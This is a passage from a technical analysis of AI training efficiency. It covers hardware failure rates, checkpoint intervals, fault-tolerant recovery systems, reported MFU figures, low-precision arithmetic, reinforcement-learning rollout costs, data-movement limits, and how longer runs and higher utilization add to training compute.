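If chips fail independently, a run with ten times as many chips will have failures ten times as often. At Llama's rate, a run on 100,000 chips would have a failure every 30 minutes. *SPARe* (2026) gives about the same figure for 96,000 chips, and one failure every five minutes for 600,000.

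Meta's experience was worse. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure every 18 minutes at that scale. It also reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers for a job on 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs to a server, the same rate on 100,000 GPUs would mean an interruption every 50 minutes. Either failures increase faster than the number of chips, or the larger cluster was less reliable for other reasons.

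Reliability differs a lot from one cluster to another. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 GPUs, or about six times the failure rate per chip in Llama's run. Newer chips aren't necessarily more reliable. According to a study cited in *Leto* (2026), H100s had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as A100s, perhaps partly because they had 2.4 times as much memory.

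Failures that produce no error message can take the longest to fix. If one chip stops responding, the others wait, and the software may not time out for 30 or 60 minutes. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that such hangs made up 10 percent of incidents on the company's clusters. One hang took engineers more than an hour and a half to diagnose. Some chips also return wrong results without any sign of a fault, and finding one such chip took more than eight hours of tests.

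A slow machine can hurt a training run almost as much as a broken one because every step lasts as long as its slowest part. If each chip had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being slow in a given step, 81 percent of steps on 16,384 chips would include at least one slow chip. *TrainMover* cites a finding that background programs and network problems can slow training by about 35 percent on average. Training continues during these slowdowns, so they lower MFU but leave productive time unchanged.

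Restarts can lower MFU too. During Beam's 21.9 days of pre-training on 6,144 chips, the job restarted after interruptions 103 times. The median time until the next training step was 9.7 minutes, but the chips then took another 34 minutes to return to 90 percent of their usual MFU. In 19 cases the job crashed again before it had fully recovered. These slow recoveries reduced average MFU from 21 to 18 percent.

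Beam's productive time was 77 percent, partly because Reflection used the cluster for other work for 1.7 days. Without those days it would have been 83 percent, which still means an average loss of about 47 minutes per recovery, far more than the 9.7-minute median. Repeated work and a few long outages probably explain most of the difference. Reflection had several power failures that took down all its machines.

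### How often to save

After a failure, training resumes from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the optimizer's data, and any work done since then must be repeated. Saving checkpoints more often reduces the repeated work but takes more time.

Suppose a save stops training for a time s, failures come every M on average, and the developer saves at intervals of t. Saving then takes up a share s/t of the time. A failure comes on average halfway between two saves and wastes t/2, which amounts to a share of t/(2M). The total loss is

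s/t + t/(2M)

Setting the derivative, −s/t² + 1/(2M), to zero gives the best interval:

t = √(2 × s × M)

At this interval the two losses are equal and add up to √(2s/M). The next table shows the formula's results for a cluster like Llama's and for one with ten times as many chips.

| Time between failures | Time to save | Best interval | Share of time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 1 minute | 19 minutes | 10.5% |
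| 18 minutes | 1 minute | 6 minutes | 33% |
| 18 minutes | 1 second | 46 seconds | 4.3% |

If a developer uses ten times as many chips and changes only how often it saves, the share of time lost rises from about a tenth to a third. This share grows only with the square root of the number of chips because the developer saves more often as failures become more frequent. Cutting the time each save takes to one second more than makes up for the extra failures.

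The simple formula becomes less accurate when losses are large, and it ignores the time a restart takes. *MoFa* gives a fuller version, in which R is the restart time:

productive time = (1 − (R + t/2)/M) ÷ (1 + s/t)

Not counting restart time, this puts the loss at 10 percent for the smaller cluster and 28 percent for the larger one. Faster saving doesn't shorten restarts. With a failure every 18 minutes, a 10-minute restart limits productive time to 8/18, or 44 percent, even if saving takes no time and no work is repeated. Salpekar and colleagues give the same figure for ordinary synchronous training on 100,000 GPUs. With one-minute saves, the formula puts productive time at only 27 percent.

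Restarts also take longer on bigger clusters. Setting up the connections between chips took Meta 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000, even with its own faster software. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites a case where this took 1,000 seconds on just 2,048 GPUs. Finding replacement machines could take another five minutes at Meta. The first training step after a restart could last several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds normally.

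### How newer systems recover

A developer that saves training progress after every step repeats very little work after a failure. ByteDance's system, ByteRobust, allows this with almost no loss of speed. Each chip copies its data to the main memory of its own machine and sends a second copy to another machine when the network would otherwise be idle. Wan and colleagues tested this on up to 16,384 GPUs, saving after every step. Each save stopped training for at most 0.04 seconds, and training slowed by less than 0.9 percent. A widely used older method stopped training for 7 to 13 seconds per save, which cut training speed by more than half when saving after every step.

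ByteRobust also shortens the search for a fault. When training hangs, it compares what the programs on all the machines are doing and removes the whole group containing those that differ from the rest. It may replace eight machines when only one or two are faulty, but this avoids leaving 9,600 chips idle during an exact diagnosis. ByteDance keeps spare machines ready with their software loaded. It calculates how many it needs from past failure rates, and four were enough for a cluster of 1,024 machines.

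Many interruptions are deliberate. Changes to code or data accounted for 17 percent of the incidents on ByteDance's clusters, and some sped up training enough to make up for the lost time. In two large runs, such changes raised MFU by factors of 1.25 and 1.58. ByteRobust applies a change without reassigning machines, which takes about 1 minute instead of 13 on 16,384 GPUs. If a change isn't urgent, ByteRobust holds it until the next failure, when training has to stop anyway.

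With these methods, ByteDance reached a productive time of up to 97 percent in a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs. Fewer failures seem to have helped as much as better recovery. Wan and colleagues list 175 resolved incidents for that run, or about one every 12 hours. A loss of 3 percent over three months is around 22 minutes per incident, compared with at most 17 minutes for Llama. But Llama had more than twice as many interruptions per chip.

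Meta found a different solution for 100,000 GPUs. Each copy of the model is spread over thousands of chips, and when a chip fails, only the copy running on it restarts while the others continue. The restarted copy fetches the current parameters directly from healthy chips. It contributes nothing to the step during which it loads them, but receives the same update as the others at the end of that step.

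In tests on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the time that all chips were idle from 10 minutes per failure to three, and raised productive time from 44 to 80 percent, still well below the 95 to 97 percent that Meta achieved on 32,000 GPUs. While a copy is missing, its chips do no useful work and each training step uses less text. Salpekar and colleagues found no significant harm to the finished model, but they had to extrapolate from experiments on 256 GPUs.

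In reinforcement learning, developers can also reduce the time lost to failures by restarting only the part that failed, because most of the chips generate attempts at tasks and only some update the model. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) describes a system that does this. In a test with a deliberate fault every ten steps, restarts took up less than 5 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent under ByteRobust, which restarts everything. In Beam's reinforcement learning, only about 16 percent of failures affected the chips that update the model.

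Simpler fixes also helped Beam's training run. Before the last fifth of the pre-training steps, Reflection changed how often it saved checkpoints, adjusted its alarms and improved its detection of faulty hardware. Productive time rose from 73 percent to 92 percent.

### How moderate losses multiply

Even if none of these losses is very large, together they can leave chips working at less than half their rated speed. The next table shows an illustrative run with no recomputation. Each figure is the share of speed left after one kind of loss, relative to what remained after the losses above it.

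| Source of loss | Share that remains |
|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication below peak speed | 0.80 |
| Idle pipeline stages | 0.81 |
| Communication that calculation can't hide | 0.85 |
| Memory-limited operations | 0.90 |
| Failures, saving and restarts | 0.90 |

The first four factors multiply to an MFU of 0.50, and all five to an overall utilization of 0.45. That is within the 30 to 50 percent that Epoch AI considers typical for large runs, and above Llama's 0.36. If the developer also had to recompute the whole forward pass, overall utilization would fall to 0.33. Removing any one loss completely would multiply utilization by at most 1.25, so a big improvement requires reducing several of them.

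Engineering can remove most of the loss from recomputation, poor scheduling, conflicts between programs and slow restarts, and nearly all of the loss from saving checkpoints. Better design can also avoid most of the idle time in pipeline stages, although the limit on batch size makes this harder as clusters grow.

Power, heat and memory bandwidth are physical limits for a given chip. A developer can improve the cooling or fuse more operations, but only a new chip design can change the ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth. Part of the gap between real and stated speed comes from how makers define the stated peak. If a maker based it on a clock speed the chip can sustain, MFU would rise even though the chip ran no faster.

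The distance between chips also imposes a physical limit. In Meta's network, a signal takes 30 times as long to reach a chip in another building as one in the same rack. Developers can keep these delays from slowing training only while the chips have enough other work to do. Hardware will also keep failing, but how much time each failure wastes depends mostly on engineering.

Utilization figures can leave out chips that a developer sets aside to keep a run reliable. Reflection used only 64 of the 72 chips in each of Beam's racks for the main job, and kept the other eight for less urgent work and as replacements. If N includes only the 64, neither MFU nor productive time accounts for the 11 percent of chips that the developer paid for but left out of the run.

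## Utilization achieved in practice, and how much room is left

Published MFU figures for pre-training range from about 20 to 55 percent. The highest come from dense models, in which every token uses every parameter. Some sparse models from 2026 have no higher MFU than GPT-3 did in 2020.

### Reported figures

Google's 2022 paper on PaLM reports an MFU of 21.3 percent for GPT-3 and 46.2 percent for PaLM. In 2024, ByteDance reached 55.2 percent on 12,288 chips with its MegaScale training system. Meta later reached 38 to 43 percent with Llama 3.1 405B, lower than both PaLM and MegaScale.

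The table also includes a small Italian model, for which *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of about 21 percent and a peak of 31 percent. The remaining rows are benchmarks, which are short runs done to measure speed. The B300 benchmarks come from *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026), a report on the Allen Institute for AI's training software. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives speeds in FLOP/s for two Chinese open models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B. Dividing these speeds by the chips' 16-bit peaks, 989 trillion FLOP/s for the H100 and 2,500 trillion for the GB200, gives the MFU.

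| Run or benchmark | Chips | Model | MFU in 16-bit formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | V100, number not public | Dense, 175B | 21% |
| PaLM (2022) | 6,144 TPU v4 | Dense, 540B | 46% |
| MegaScale (2024) | 12,288 A100-class | Dense, 175B | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 8,192 to 16,384 H100 | Dense, 405B | 38–43% |
| EngGPT2 (2026) | Up to 512 A100 | Sparse, 3B of 16B active | 21% |
| Beam (2026) | 6,144 GB300 | Sparse, 23B of 501B active | 21% steady, 18% average |
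| Olmo-core benchmarks (2026) | 16 to 512 B300 | Sparse, 2B of 13B to 15B of 296B active | 34–40% |
| Qwen3-235B benchmark (2026) | 256 H100 | Sparse, 22B of 235B active | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B benchmark (2026) | 256 GB200 | Sparse, 22B of 235B active | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 benchmark (2026) | 256 GB200 | Sparse, 37B of 685B active | 34% |

The benchmarks overstate the utilization that real training runs achieve. Tao and colleagues report the highest speed they saw for each setup, and they assigned tokens to experts at random, which keeps the load on the chips even. With the model's own routing, training was about 1 percent slower for the smallest model and 9 percent slower for the next size up. NVIDIA also forced an even load. Neither group tested more than 512 chips on the newest hardware, so failures and slow machines hardly affected the results.

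The compute identity uses overall utilization, which is MFU multiplied by the share of time spent productively. For Beam, an average MFU of 18 percent and productive time of 77 percent give 14 percent. An estimate from the model's size and training data gives nearly the same result. Training 23.4 billion active parameters on 23.8 trillion tokens takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 13 percent of what 6,144 chips could do at peak speed in 21.9 days. Llama 3.1 405B reached 36 percent on much older chips.

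xAI may have done worse than Reflection. The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* reports an internal memo that put the company's MFU at about 11 percent. xAI had around 500,000 NVIDIA chips at the time. A researcher at a rival firm called 11 percent appallingly low but added that most of xAI's competitors had trouble getting above 40. The memo's figure may cover the whole fleet, including chips that sat idle between experiments. In that case it is closer to overall utilization than to MFU.

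### Why newer figures can be lower

Sparse models spend less of their time on the large matrix multiplications that chips do best. NVIDIA found that these multiplications took about 70 percent of the time in Llama 3 405B but less than half in DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 has 18 times as many parameters as it uses for any one token. The chips must store and update all of them, while the useful arithmetic grows only with the active ones. Each expert's matrices are also small. Choosing experts and rearranging the tokens adds about 9 percent to the time for a layer even after optimization, and sending tokens to experts on other machines can take up to 60 percent of training time without optimization.

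Better software recovers some of this loss. In the first version of Tao and colleagues' software, adding experts slowed training even though the work per token barely changed. After a redesign, models with 70 billion and 137 billion total parameters, each with about 7.4 billion active, trained at almost the same speed.

Developers have a good reason to accept the remaining loss. According to NVIDIA, recent sparse models cost roughly a tenth as much to train as dense models of the same quality. A developer that switches to a sparse model may therefore lose a third of its utilization and still have far more effective compute.

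Faster chips seem to lower utilization only slightly. The GB200's 16-bit peak is 2.5 times the H100's, and Qwen3-235B trained 2.3 times as fast on it, so MFU fell only from 32 to 30 percent. NVIDIA sped up the connections between chips as well as the arithmetic, and the 72 GB200s in a rack can exchange data at speeds that H100s reach only within a group of eight. With communication no longer limiting speed, the main bottleneck became the CPUs that send instructions to the GB200s. EngGPT2's 21 percent MFU on A100s, which date from 2020, also suggests that new hardware isn't the main reason for low utilization.

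Beam's 21 percent utilization is harder to explain. The largest 16-bit model in Tao and colleagues' benchmarks reached 34 percent, with about the same share of active parameters and measured against the same peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s. Learned routing could explain about a quarter of the gap if it slowed Beam by the same 9 percent as in their tests. Reflection also kept some of the data that passes between layers in 32-bit numbers for stability, which doubled the bytes moved for that data. The rest of the gap probably comes from Beam's larger cluster and less mature software, and engineers can improve the software.

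Training on long texts appears to lower MFU further. Beam's MFU fell to 13.7 percent on texts of about 32,000 tokens and 7.7 percent on texts of about 512,000, and EngGPT2's fell to 14 percent in its long-text stage. Some of Beam's drop arises because Reflection doesn't count the work done by attention, which takes a growing share of the total as texts get longer. NVIDIA does count it, and reports that Qwen3-235B on GB300 chips ran at 974 trillion FLOP/s on texts of 4,096 tokens and 1,150 trillion on texts of 131,072, even though it processed fewer than a quarter as many tokens per second on the longer texts.

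### Fewer bits per number

MFU usually falls when a developer switches to numbers with fewer bits, as it did on the RTX 4090 gaming card. In NVIDIA's benchmark of DeepSeek-V3 on GB200 chips, switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic raised training speed by 22 percent, from 3,298 to 4,020 tokens a second per chip. The chip's peak speed doubled, to 5,000 trillion FLOP/s, so MFU fell from 34 to 21 percent. The 8-bit peak of GB300 chips is also twice their 16-bit peak, according to *Mixture-of-Kittens* (2026).

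The effect is larger with 4-bit formats. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, Hu (2026) trained a dense 8-billion-parameter model on up to 160 billion tokens in several formats. NVFP4 and MXFP4 are 4-bit formats that store a shared scale for each small group of numbers. The GB200's peak in 4-bit arithmetic is 10,000 trillion FLOP/s (*LatentMoE*, 2026), four times its 16-bit peak. The percentages in the table are based on Hu's count of 57.9 billion operations per token.

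| Format | Tokens per second per chip | Share of the format's own peak | Share of the 16-bit peak | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 18,800 | 44% | 44% | Baseline |
| NVFP4, NVIDIA's software | 27,600 | 16% | 64% | 1.34% higher |
| MXFP4, Hu's software | 37,200 | 22% | 86% | 2.11% higher |

The same MXFP4 run has an MFU of 22 or 86 percent, depending on the denominator. Both numbers are correct, but an MFU of 86 percent doesn't mean that only 14 percent of the chip's speed is unused.

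Throughput rises less than peak speed because shorter numbers speed up only part of each step. If that part takes up a share m of the original time and becomes k times as fast, the whole step speeds up by

1 ÷ (1 − m + m/k)

For DeepSeek-V3, k was 2 and the speedup was 1.22, which implies that m was about 0.36. Even infinitely fast arithmetic would have made training only 1.6 times as fast. For Hu's MXFP4 run, k was 4 and the speedup was 1.98, so m was about 0.66 and the maximum speedup was 2.9. These values of m are approximate because converting numbers between formats adds work, and Hu's software also saves time elsewhere by converting numbers and arranging them in memory in one operation.

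In the identity C = N × P × U × T, the gain from lower-precision arithmetic belongs in P, the peak speed for the format in use. Switching DeepSeek-V3 to 8-bit arithmetic doubles P and multiplies U by 0.61, so compute rises 1.22-fold. Keeping the 16-bit peak as P and putting the gain in U gives the same total, but putting it in both would count it twice. Putting it in P keeps U from exceeding 1, except on chips that run above their rated clock speed. If P stayed at the 16-bit peak, a good 4-bit run could push U above 1.

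Like utilization, this source of growth has a limit. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so halving the number of bits twice more would leave four values and then two. Going from 16 bits to 4 can raise P at most fourfold on these chips, and Hu got about half of that in practice. A developer that already trains in 8-bit arithmetic has less to gain.

Shorter numbers can also make training less effective. A 4-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one toward training compute, but Hu's 4-bit runs ended with a higher loss. Suppose doubling the compute lowers the loss by 3.5 percent. The MXFP4 run's 2.11 percent penalty would then cancel a 1.5-fold increase in compute, making the run only 1.3 times as productive as the 16-bit run, rather than twice. When Hu kept the last four blocks of the model in 16-bit numbers, the run was 1.44 times as fast as the 16-bit one and its loss was 0.87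 percent higher. On the same assumption, it would be about 1.2 times as productive. Training loss is an imperfect guide, because the ranking of the formats changed when Hu tested the finished models on tasks.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, much of the time goes to generating the attempts that the model learns from. Gholipour et al. (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, timed the first 60 steps of training a 32-billion-parameter model. Generation took 49 percent of the time on average, and 58 percent when they lengthened the responses to imitate long reasoning. *DORA* (2026) gives a range of 50 to 80 percent.

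Generation uses very little of a chip's arithmetic speed, because the model writes each response only a few tokens at a time and has to read its parameters from memory for every pass. *FlashNext-RL* (Yao and He, 2026) gives enough detail to estimate how little. Yao and He trained a sparse model with 125 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active, to write software. One server of eight B200 chips did the training, and three more generated the model's attempts.

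Each copy of the model that generated text ran on four chips and had about 77 attempts in progress at a time. A small extra component predicted the next three tokens of each attempt, so one pass through the model handled up to four tokens per attempt, or 308 in all. With each token going to 10 of the 512 experts in a layer, an expert processed about six tokens per pass on average. Each 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes and is used in two operations per token, so the chip did about six operations for each byte it read. It needs nearly 300 to reach full speed, and memory bandwidth therefore limited the expert calculations to about 2 percent of peak.

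The measured speed was lower still, at about 710 tokens a second per chip. At roughly 13 billion operations per token, that is 0.4 percent of a 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s. This excludes the work of reading prompts and the results of commands, although the chips had most of that text stored from earlier turns. The training server processed 4,438 tokens a second per chip at 39.1 billion operations each, for an MFU of 7.7 percent. All 32 chips together would average about 2 percent even if the training server never had to wait.

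Running more attempts at once helps up to a point. In Yao and He's tests, speed rose until there were 26 attempts per chip, but was more than a quarter lower at 35, probably because the chips ran short of memory for the text of all the attempts. On the training side, better software raised processing speed 11-fold from about 395 tokens a second per chip. The gain was that large mostly because existing software suited this unusual model badly, so a project with more ordinary software couldn't expect a similar one.

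This was a small system, but large ones have a similar imbalance. Reflection ran Beam's reinforcement learning for about four weeks on roughly 10,500 chips. It used 3.9 to 5.4 chips for generation for every chip that trained, which left only about 1,600 to 2,100 for training. If the training chips had an MFU of 14 percent and the generation chips 1 percent, the average would be 3 to 4 percent. The reinforcement learning would then have performed only about half as many operations as pre-training, even though it took more than twice as many chip-days.

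### What asynchronous training recovers

In the simplest, synchronous design, no update can start until the slowest attempt in the batch is finished, so most chips wait. An asynchronous system keeps generating new attempts while the training chips work on finished ones. *MOLT* (2026) compared the two designs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 16 chips. The asynchronous version finished 12,000 updates in 68.55 hours instead of 164.77, which is 2.4 times as fast. Halfway through, average accuracy on five mathematics tests was almost the same, at 48.80 percent against 48.91.

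Overlapping two stages can at most halve the total time, and only if they take equally long. A gain of 2.4x must therefore include a good deal of time saved by not waiting for slow attempts. This waiting is greatest on long tasks that use tools, because attempts at them vary greatly in length.

Large developers already use this method. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports asynchronous training for nearly all of the company's reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's system alternates between generating and training on the same chips, and interrupts unfinished attempts once it has enough data for an update. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes the alternative, in which separate groups of chips generate and train at the same time. The best balance between the groups changes as responses get longer or tasks get harder. This is one reason existing asynchronous systems still leave chips idle, according to *ReFlow*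 (2026).

Asynchronous training also risks lowering quality, because a long attempt may begin under one version of the model and end under another. MOLT's result is reassuring, but only for a small model. Asynchronous training also doesn't make generation itself faster. Reflection's system was fully asynchronous and still needed about four-fifths of its chips to generate attempts.

### How large a run can get before data movement slows it

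Larger clusters will worsen some of the losses that developers already face, because dividing the same model among more chips gives each chip less arithmetic to do for every number it sends or receives. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates that, with 2024 technology and a three-month run, utilization begins to fall substantially at about 10²⁸ FLOP, and a run of more than about 10³¹ FLOP is impossible at any utilization. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a plain-language version of the same research, puts the two limits at 2 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

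The model of training includes only the large matrix multiplications, with the work spread evenly among experts. Training data grows in proportion to model size, at 20 tokens per parameter for a dense model, and the batch grows with the cube root of the number of parameters. A program searches for the best way to divide the work among chips. Most of these simplifications are optimistic, so real runs would probably do worse under the same assumptions about batches and hardware.

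A matrix multiplication is like a block whose volume is the arithmetic and whose surface area is the data that the chips have to move. With eight times as many chips, each chip's block is half as long on every side, so the chip does an eighth of the arithmetic but moves a quarter of the data. This doubles the data moved per operation, and with enough chips, each one spends more time waiting for data than calculating.

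Copying the model runs into the same problem. In each step, every copy must receive about two numbers per parameter to combine its corrections with the others'. It does six operations per parameter for each token, or three for every number it receives, whatever the size of the model. An H100 that receives 50 gigabytes a second, as each chip in Beam's cluster did between racks, gets 25 billion 16-bit numbers a second. To run at its peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, it needs about 40,000 operations per number, so each copy must process about 13,000 tokens per step. A batch of 16 million tokens, the size Meta used for most of Llama's pre-training, is enough for about 1,200 copies.

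At Llama's overall utilization, a run of 10²⁸ FLOP in 90 days would need about 3.6 million H100s. If the run used 1,200 copies of the model, each copy would have to span 3,000 chips. Its matrices would be cut into thin slices, and the chips holding them would have to communicate constantly. A developer can avoid some of this slicing by using a larger batch, which allows more copies, but only up to the limit on useful batch size.

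The upper limit comes from latency, the minimum time a message takes however short it is. Suppose a dense model has N parameters and L layers, and trains on 20N tokens in batches of B. It takes 20N/B steps, so in a run of duration T each step can last at most TB/(20N). A step needs at least four exchanges per layer, one after another, each lasting at least t. The run is possible only if

4 × L × t ≤ T × B ÷ (20 × N)

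or, solving for the size of the model,

N ≤ T × B ÷ (80 × L × t)

Epoch AI assumes a three-month training run, a batch of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and 9 microseconds per exchange between chips. Under these assumptions, the largest possible model has about 400 trillion parameters and takes 2 × 10³¹ FLOP to train. Adding chips doesn't raise this limit, because the steps have to run one after another.

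### How a longer run moves the limit

Duration appears in the numerator of the last formula. If the batch size and the number of layers stay the same, a run three times as long can train a model with three times as many parameters on three times as much text, so the latency limit rises ninefold. Epoch AI expects batch size and the number of layers to grow at similar rates and their effects on the limit to roughly cancel out.

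The lower limit moves too, because a longer run needs fewer chips. A nine-month run reaches 10²⁸ FLOP with 1.2 million H100s instead of 3.6 million. Each chip has more work to do in every step and spends a smaller share of its time exchanging data. How far the limit moves depends on how many chips larger runs can keep busy. Suppose this number grows as C^β, with β between 0 and 1. A run needs chips in proportion to C/T, so the largest efficient run grows as

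T^(1/(1 − β))

Tripling the duration triples the limit if larger runs can't use any more chips efficiently (β = 0), and raises it by more if they can. A nine-month run should therefore be able to reach at least 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP without losing utilization, or 6 × 10²⁸ by Epoch AI's figure.

The largest known run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, one-twentieth of the compute at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilization to fall. At the recent growth rate of 4.17x a year, runs would reach that point in about two years. Newer evidence suggests that the drop may come much later, mainly because batches can be larger than they assumed. Epoch AI recalculated the limit using a 2024 result that the best batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training text. In that calculation, utilization starts to fall at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

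Recent work also suggests that larger batches can be useful. Tao and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that a common method for estimating the largest useful batch can be too low by orders of magnitude. They also trained a sparse model with only 3.2 billion active parameters, using batches that grew to 25 million tokens. That is six times the batch size in Epoch AI's latency calculation, and using it there would raise the limit about 40-fold. Whether such batches still work well for models thousands of times larger is unknown.

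Hardware may help less. The H100 has a lower efficient limit than the older A100 because its arithmetic speed rose more than the speed of its connections. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think that better connections could extend the limits by at most a factor of 100. Racks that join 72 chips at high speed are a step in that direction. For the next two years or so, data movement will probably make high utilization harder to achieve, but not impossible. Past 10²⁸ FLOP, a developer's utilization could fall as it adds chips unless it finds ways to use larger batches.

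### The gain still available

How much a developer can still gain depends mostly on its current utilization. The next table gives a range for pre-training, with the number format held fixed.

| Starting point | Overall utilization | Level it could reach | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, like Llama 3.1 405B | 0.36 | 0.45 to 0.60 | 1.25x to 1.7x |
| Low, like Beam | 0.14 | 0.35 to 0.50 | 2.5x to 3.6x |

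For the typical case, reaching 0.45 requires PaLM's MFU and a productive time a little above 95 percent. ByteDance and Meta have both reached that productive time on large clusters. With the same productive time, MegaScale's MFU would give 0.52, a gain of about 1.4x. The top of the range, 0.60, needs an MFU of about 63 percent. Nothing in the table comes close to that, and it would leave little room for any loss beyond what chips already lose on large matrix multiplications. A doubling to 0.72 looks out of reach for a large run on current chips.

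A developer that starts as low as Reflection did has much more to gain. It could reach 0.35 by sustaining the roughly 37 percent MFU that Tao and colleagues measured on similar chips, again with productive time of about 95 percent. This seems realistic, since Reflection had already raised productive time to 92 percent by the end of pre-training. Reaching 0.50 would take a higher MFU than that of any sparse model in the table. If xAI's 11 percent is an overall figure, xAI could gain about 3.2x to 4.5x, somewhat more than Reflection.

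Typical developers may not achieve even the smaller gain in full. Sparser models and larger clusters both reduce utilization, and developers will accept lower utilization when it produces a better model. A 1.4x gain would take between three and four years at 1.1x a year, the slow upward trend among past frontier models.

Reinforcement learning needs a separate estimate, and there is too little public data to make a good one. Its utilization is so low that a several-fold improvement is plausible, particularly for a developer that still trains synchronously. But memory speed limits generation to a much lower maximum utilization than pre-training can reach. If reinforcement learning takes a growing share of chip time, a developer's average utilization could fall even while both kinds of training become more efficient.

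## How much longer runs and higher utilization can add together

A developer that trains for longer and also raises its utilization multiplies the two gains, because both are factors in C = N × P × U × T. With the same chips before and after, the combined gain is

M = (new duration ÷ old duration) × (new utilization ÷ old utilization)

Going from three months at 40 percent utilization to nine months at 50 percent gives 3 × 1.25, or 3.75 times the training compute. That sounds like a lot, but frontier compute grows by more than that in a year. If compute grows by a multiple G each year, a gain of M is worth this many years of growth:

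ln M ÷ ln G

A 3.75x increase equals about 0.92 years of growth at 4.2x a year (ln 3.75 ÷ ln 4.2 = 1.32 ÷ 1.44). The table also uses a newer rate from Epoch AI, which finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020.

| Start | End | Gain in compute | Years of growth at 4.2x | Years of growth at 5x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months, 40% | 9 months, 50% | 3.75x | 0.9 | 0.8 |
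| 3 months, 40% | 9 months, 60% | 4.5x | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 3 months, 40% | 12 months, 80% | 8x | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 6 months, 40% | 9 months, 50% | 1.9x | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 months, 20% | 9 months, 50% | 7.5x | 1.4 | 1.3 |

The 8x gain is an upper limit, since even 72 percent utilization looks unachievable for a large run on current chips. The full 8x would still equal less than a year and a half of growth in training compute.

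The case that starts from 20 percent fits a developer like Reflection, whose Beam run had an overall utilization of only 14 percent. A developer starting at 20 percent can gain twice as much as one starting at 40 percent, but doubling its utilization to 40 percent only brings it level with better-run clusters. The compute of the largest runs rises by the full 7.5x only if the developer with the largest run also has unusually low utilization.

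These are gains in the number of operations. For a fixed budget and release date, effective compute improves much less, because a longer run has to start with older chips and algorithms.

Developers can use the gain gradually, and it lasts longer while chips keep supplying their part of the growth in compute. Longer runs have raised compute 1.53x a year. At that pace, a 3.75x gain would last 3.1 years and an 8x gain would last 4.9 years.

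### The inputs that matter most

A 10 percent error in any of the four inputs changes the gain by about 10 percent, so the inputs with the widest ranges matter most. The next table varies one input at a time and holds the others at their values for the move from 3-month runs at 40 percent utilization to 9-month runs at 50 percent.

| Input | Range | Gain in compute | Years of growth at 4.2x |
|---|---|---|---|
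| Utilization at the start | 14% to 40% | 10.7x to 3.75x | 1.7 to 0.9 |
| Duration at the start | 3 to 6 months | 3.75x to 1.9x | 0.9 to 0.4 |
| Duration limit | 6.1 to 14.2 months | 2.5x to 5.9x | 0.6 to 1.2 |
| Utilization at the end | 45% to 60% | 3.4x to 4.5x | 0.8 to 1.0 |

Epoch AI calculated the range for the duration limit from its uncertainty about chips and algorithms. Utilization at the start matters most, and it is hard for outsiders to know.

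Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest known training run, took 246 million hours of H100 time. Together with the estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, that implies 565 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or 57 percent of the 16-bit peak, which would be higher than MegaScale's 55 percent MFU. If xAI trained in 8-bit numbers, the same speed would be 29 percent of the 8-bit peak. The internal xAI memo put the company's MFU at about 11 percent. A developer at 11 percent could still gain a great deal from higher utilization, but one at 57 percent would already be past the 50 percent assumed here. Epoch AI warns that its Grok 4 figures rest largely on vague public statements, so either the chip-time or the FLOP estimate could be far off.

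The starting duration is also less certain than the three-month plateau suggests. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 for between 90 and 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. Starting from 165 days, moving to nine months and 50 percent utilization would raise training compute by a factor of only 2.1.

The least favourable value of every input gives a gain of 1.1x, and the most favourable gives about 20x. At 4.2x a year, those gains equal a month and a little over two years of growth. The range in years is fairly narrow because years of growth rise with the logarithm of the gain. The assumed growth rate has little effect. A 3.75x gain equals 1.0 years of growth at the low end of Epoch AI's range (3.74x a year) and 0.9 years at the high end (4.62x a year).

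### Growth after runs stop getting longer

Lengthening runs gives a one-time gain, but growth in training compute has depended partly on runs getting longer every year. When runs stop getting longer, growth in Epoch AI's breakdown falls from 1.41 × 1.69 × 1.53 = 3.65x a year to 1.41 × 1.69 = 2.38x. A tenfold increase in compute then takes 32 months instead of 21.

| Years after runs stop lengthening | Compute on the old trend | Compute without longer runs | Distance below trend |
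|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6x | 2.4x | 1.5x |
| 2 | 13x | 5.7x | 2.3x |
| 3 | 48x | 14x | 3.6x |
| 4 | 177x | 32x | 5.5x |

After four years, compute is less than a fifth of what the old trend would have produced.

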